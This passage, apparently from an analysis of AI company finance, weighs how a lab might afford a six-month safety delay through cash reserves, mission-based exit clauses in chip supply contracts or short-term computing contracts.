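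A company could go further and set money aside. The invented company would need $7.5 billion to get through its six-month delay. Reserving that much would leave $12.5 billion, enough to cover its ordinary losses for two and a half years instead of four. Directors who fear losing a race may not accept that. Executives might also be tempted to spend the reserve on chips, so it would be safer if a mission guardian had to approve any withdrawal. The company would need legal advice on how to keep the reserve out of creditors' reach if it went bankrupt.

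Another option is a mission-based exit right in supply contracts, which would let a company suspend its payments during a genuine safety delay. Suppose the invented company has a 5% chance each year of needing to suspend payments for six months. If its suppliers couldn't rent the chips to anyone else, they would lose $15 billion per suspension, or an average of $750 million a year. They could cover the average loss by charging about 2.5% more.

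The right might be cheaper than that now. Short-term computing power is expensive because demand is high, so a supplier could probably find another customer quickly. Finding one would be much harder if the whole industry paused at once, as many safety advocates want.

Suppliers would worry that an AI company could abuse a clause excusing safety delays. Commercial contracts often excuse a company from performing when a war or natural disaster prevents it, but neither side controls those events. An AI company would decide for itself when to delay for safety, so one that had ordered too many chips could falsely cite a safety issue. An independent body might therefore have to certify the reason for the delay. If a supplier had borrowed to buy the chips, its lenders would probably have to agree to the clause too, since they would be relying on the AI company's payments.

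Sharma gives no example of a company that has funded a pause in this way, and published accounts of Anthropic's cloud contracts mention no exits based on its mission, only exits on other grounds. The closest precedent is OpenAI's early partnership with Microsoft, in which OpenAI kept the right to withhold technology if licensing it would harm the mission. That right limited what OpenAI had to deliver to a partner but didn't excuse it from any payments.

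Anthropic's 90-day exit from the SpaceX contract could serve much the same purpose as a mission-based right, without requiring anyone to certify Anthropic's reasons. A company that wants to be able to stop might therefore do better to keep more of its computing on short contracts and accept the higher price.
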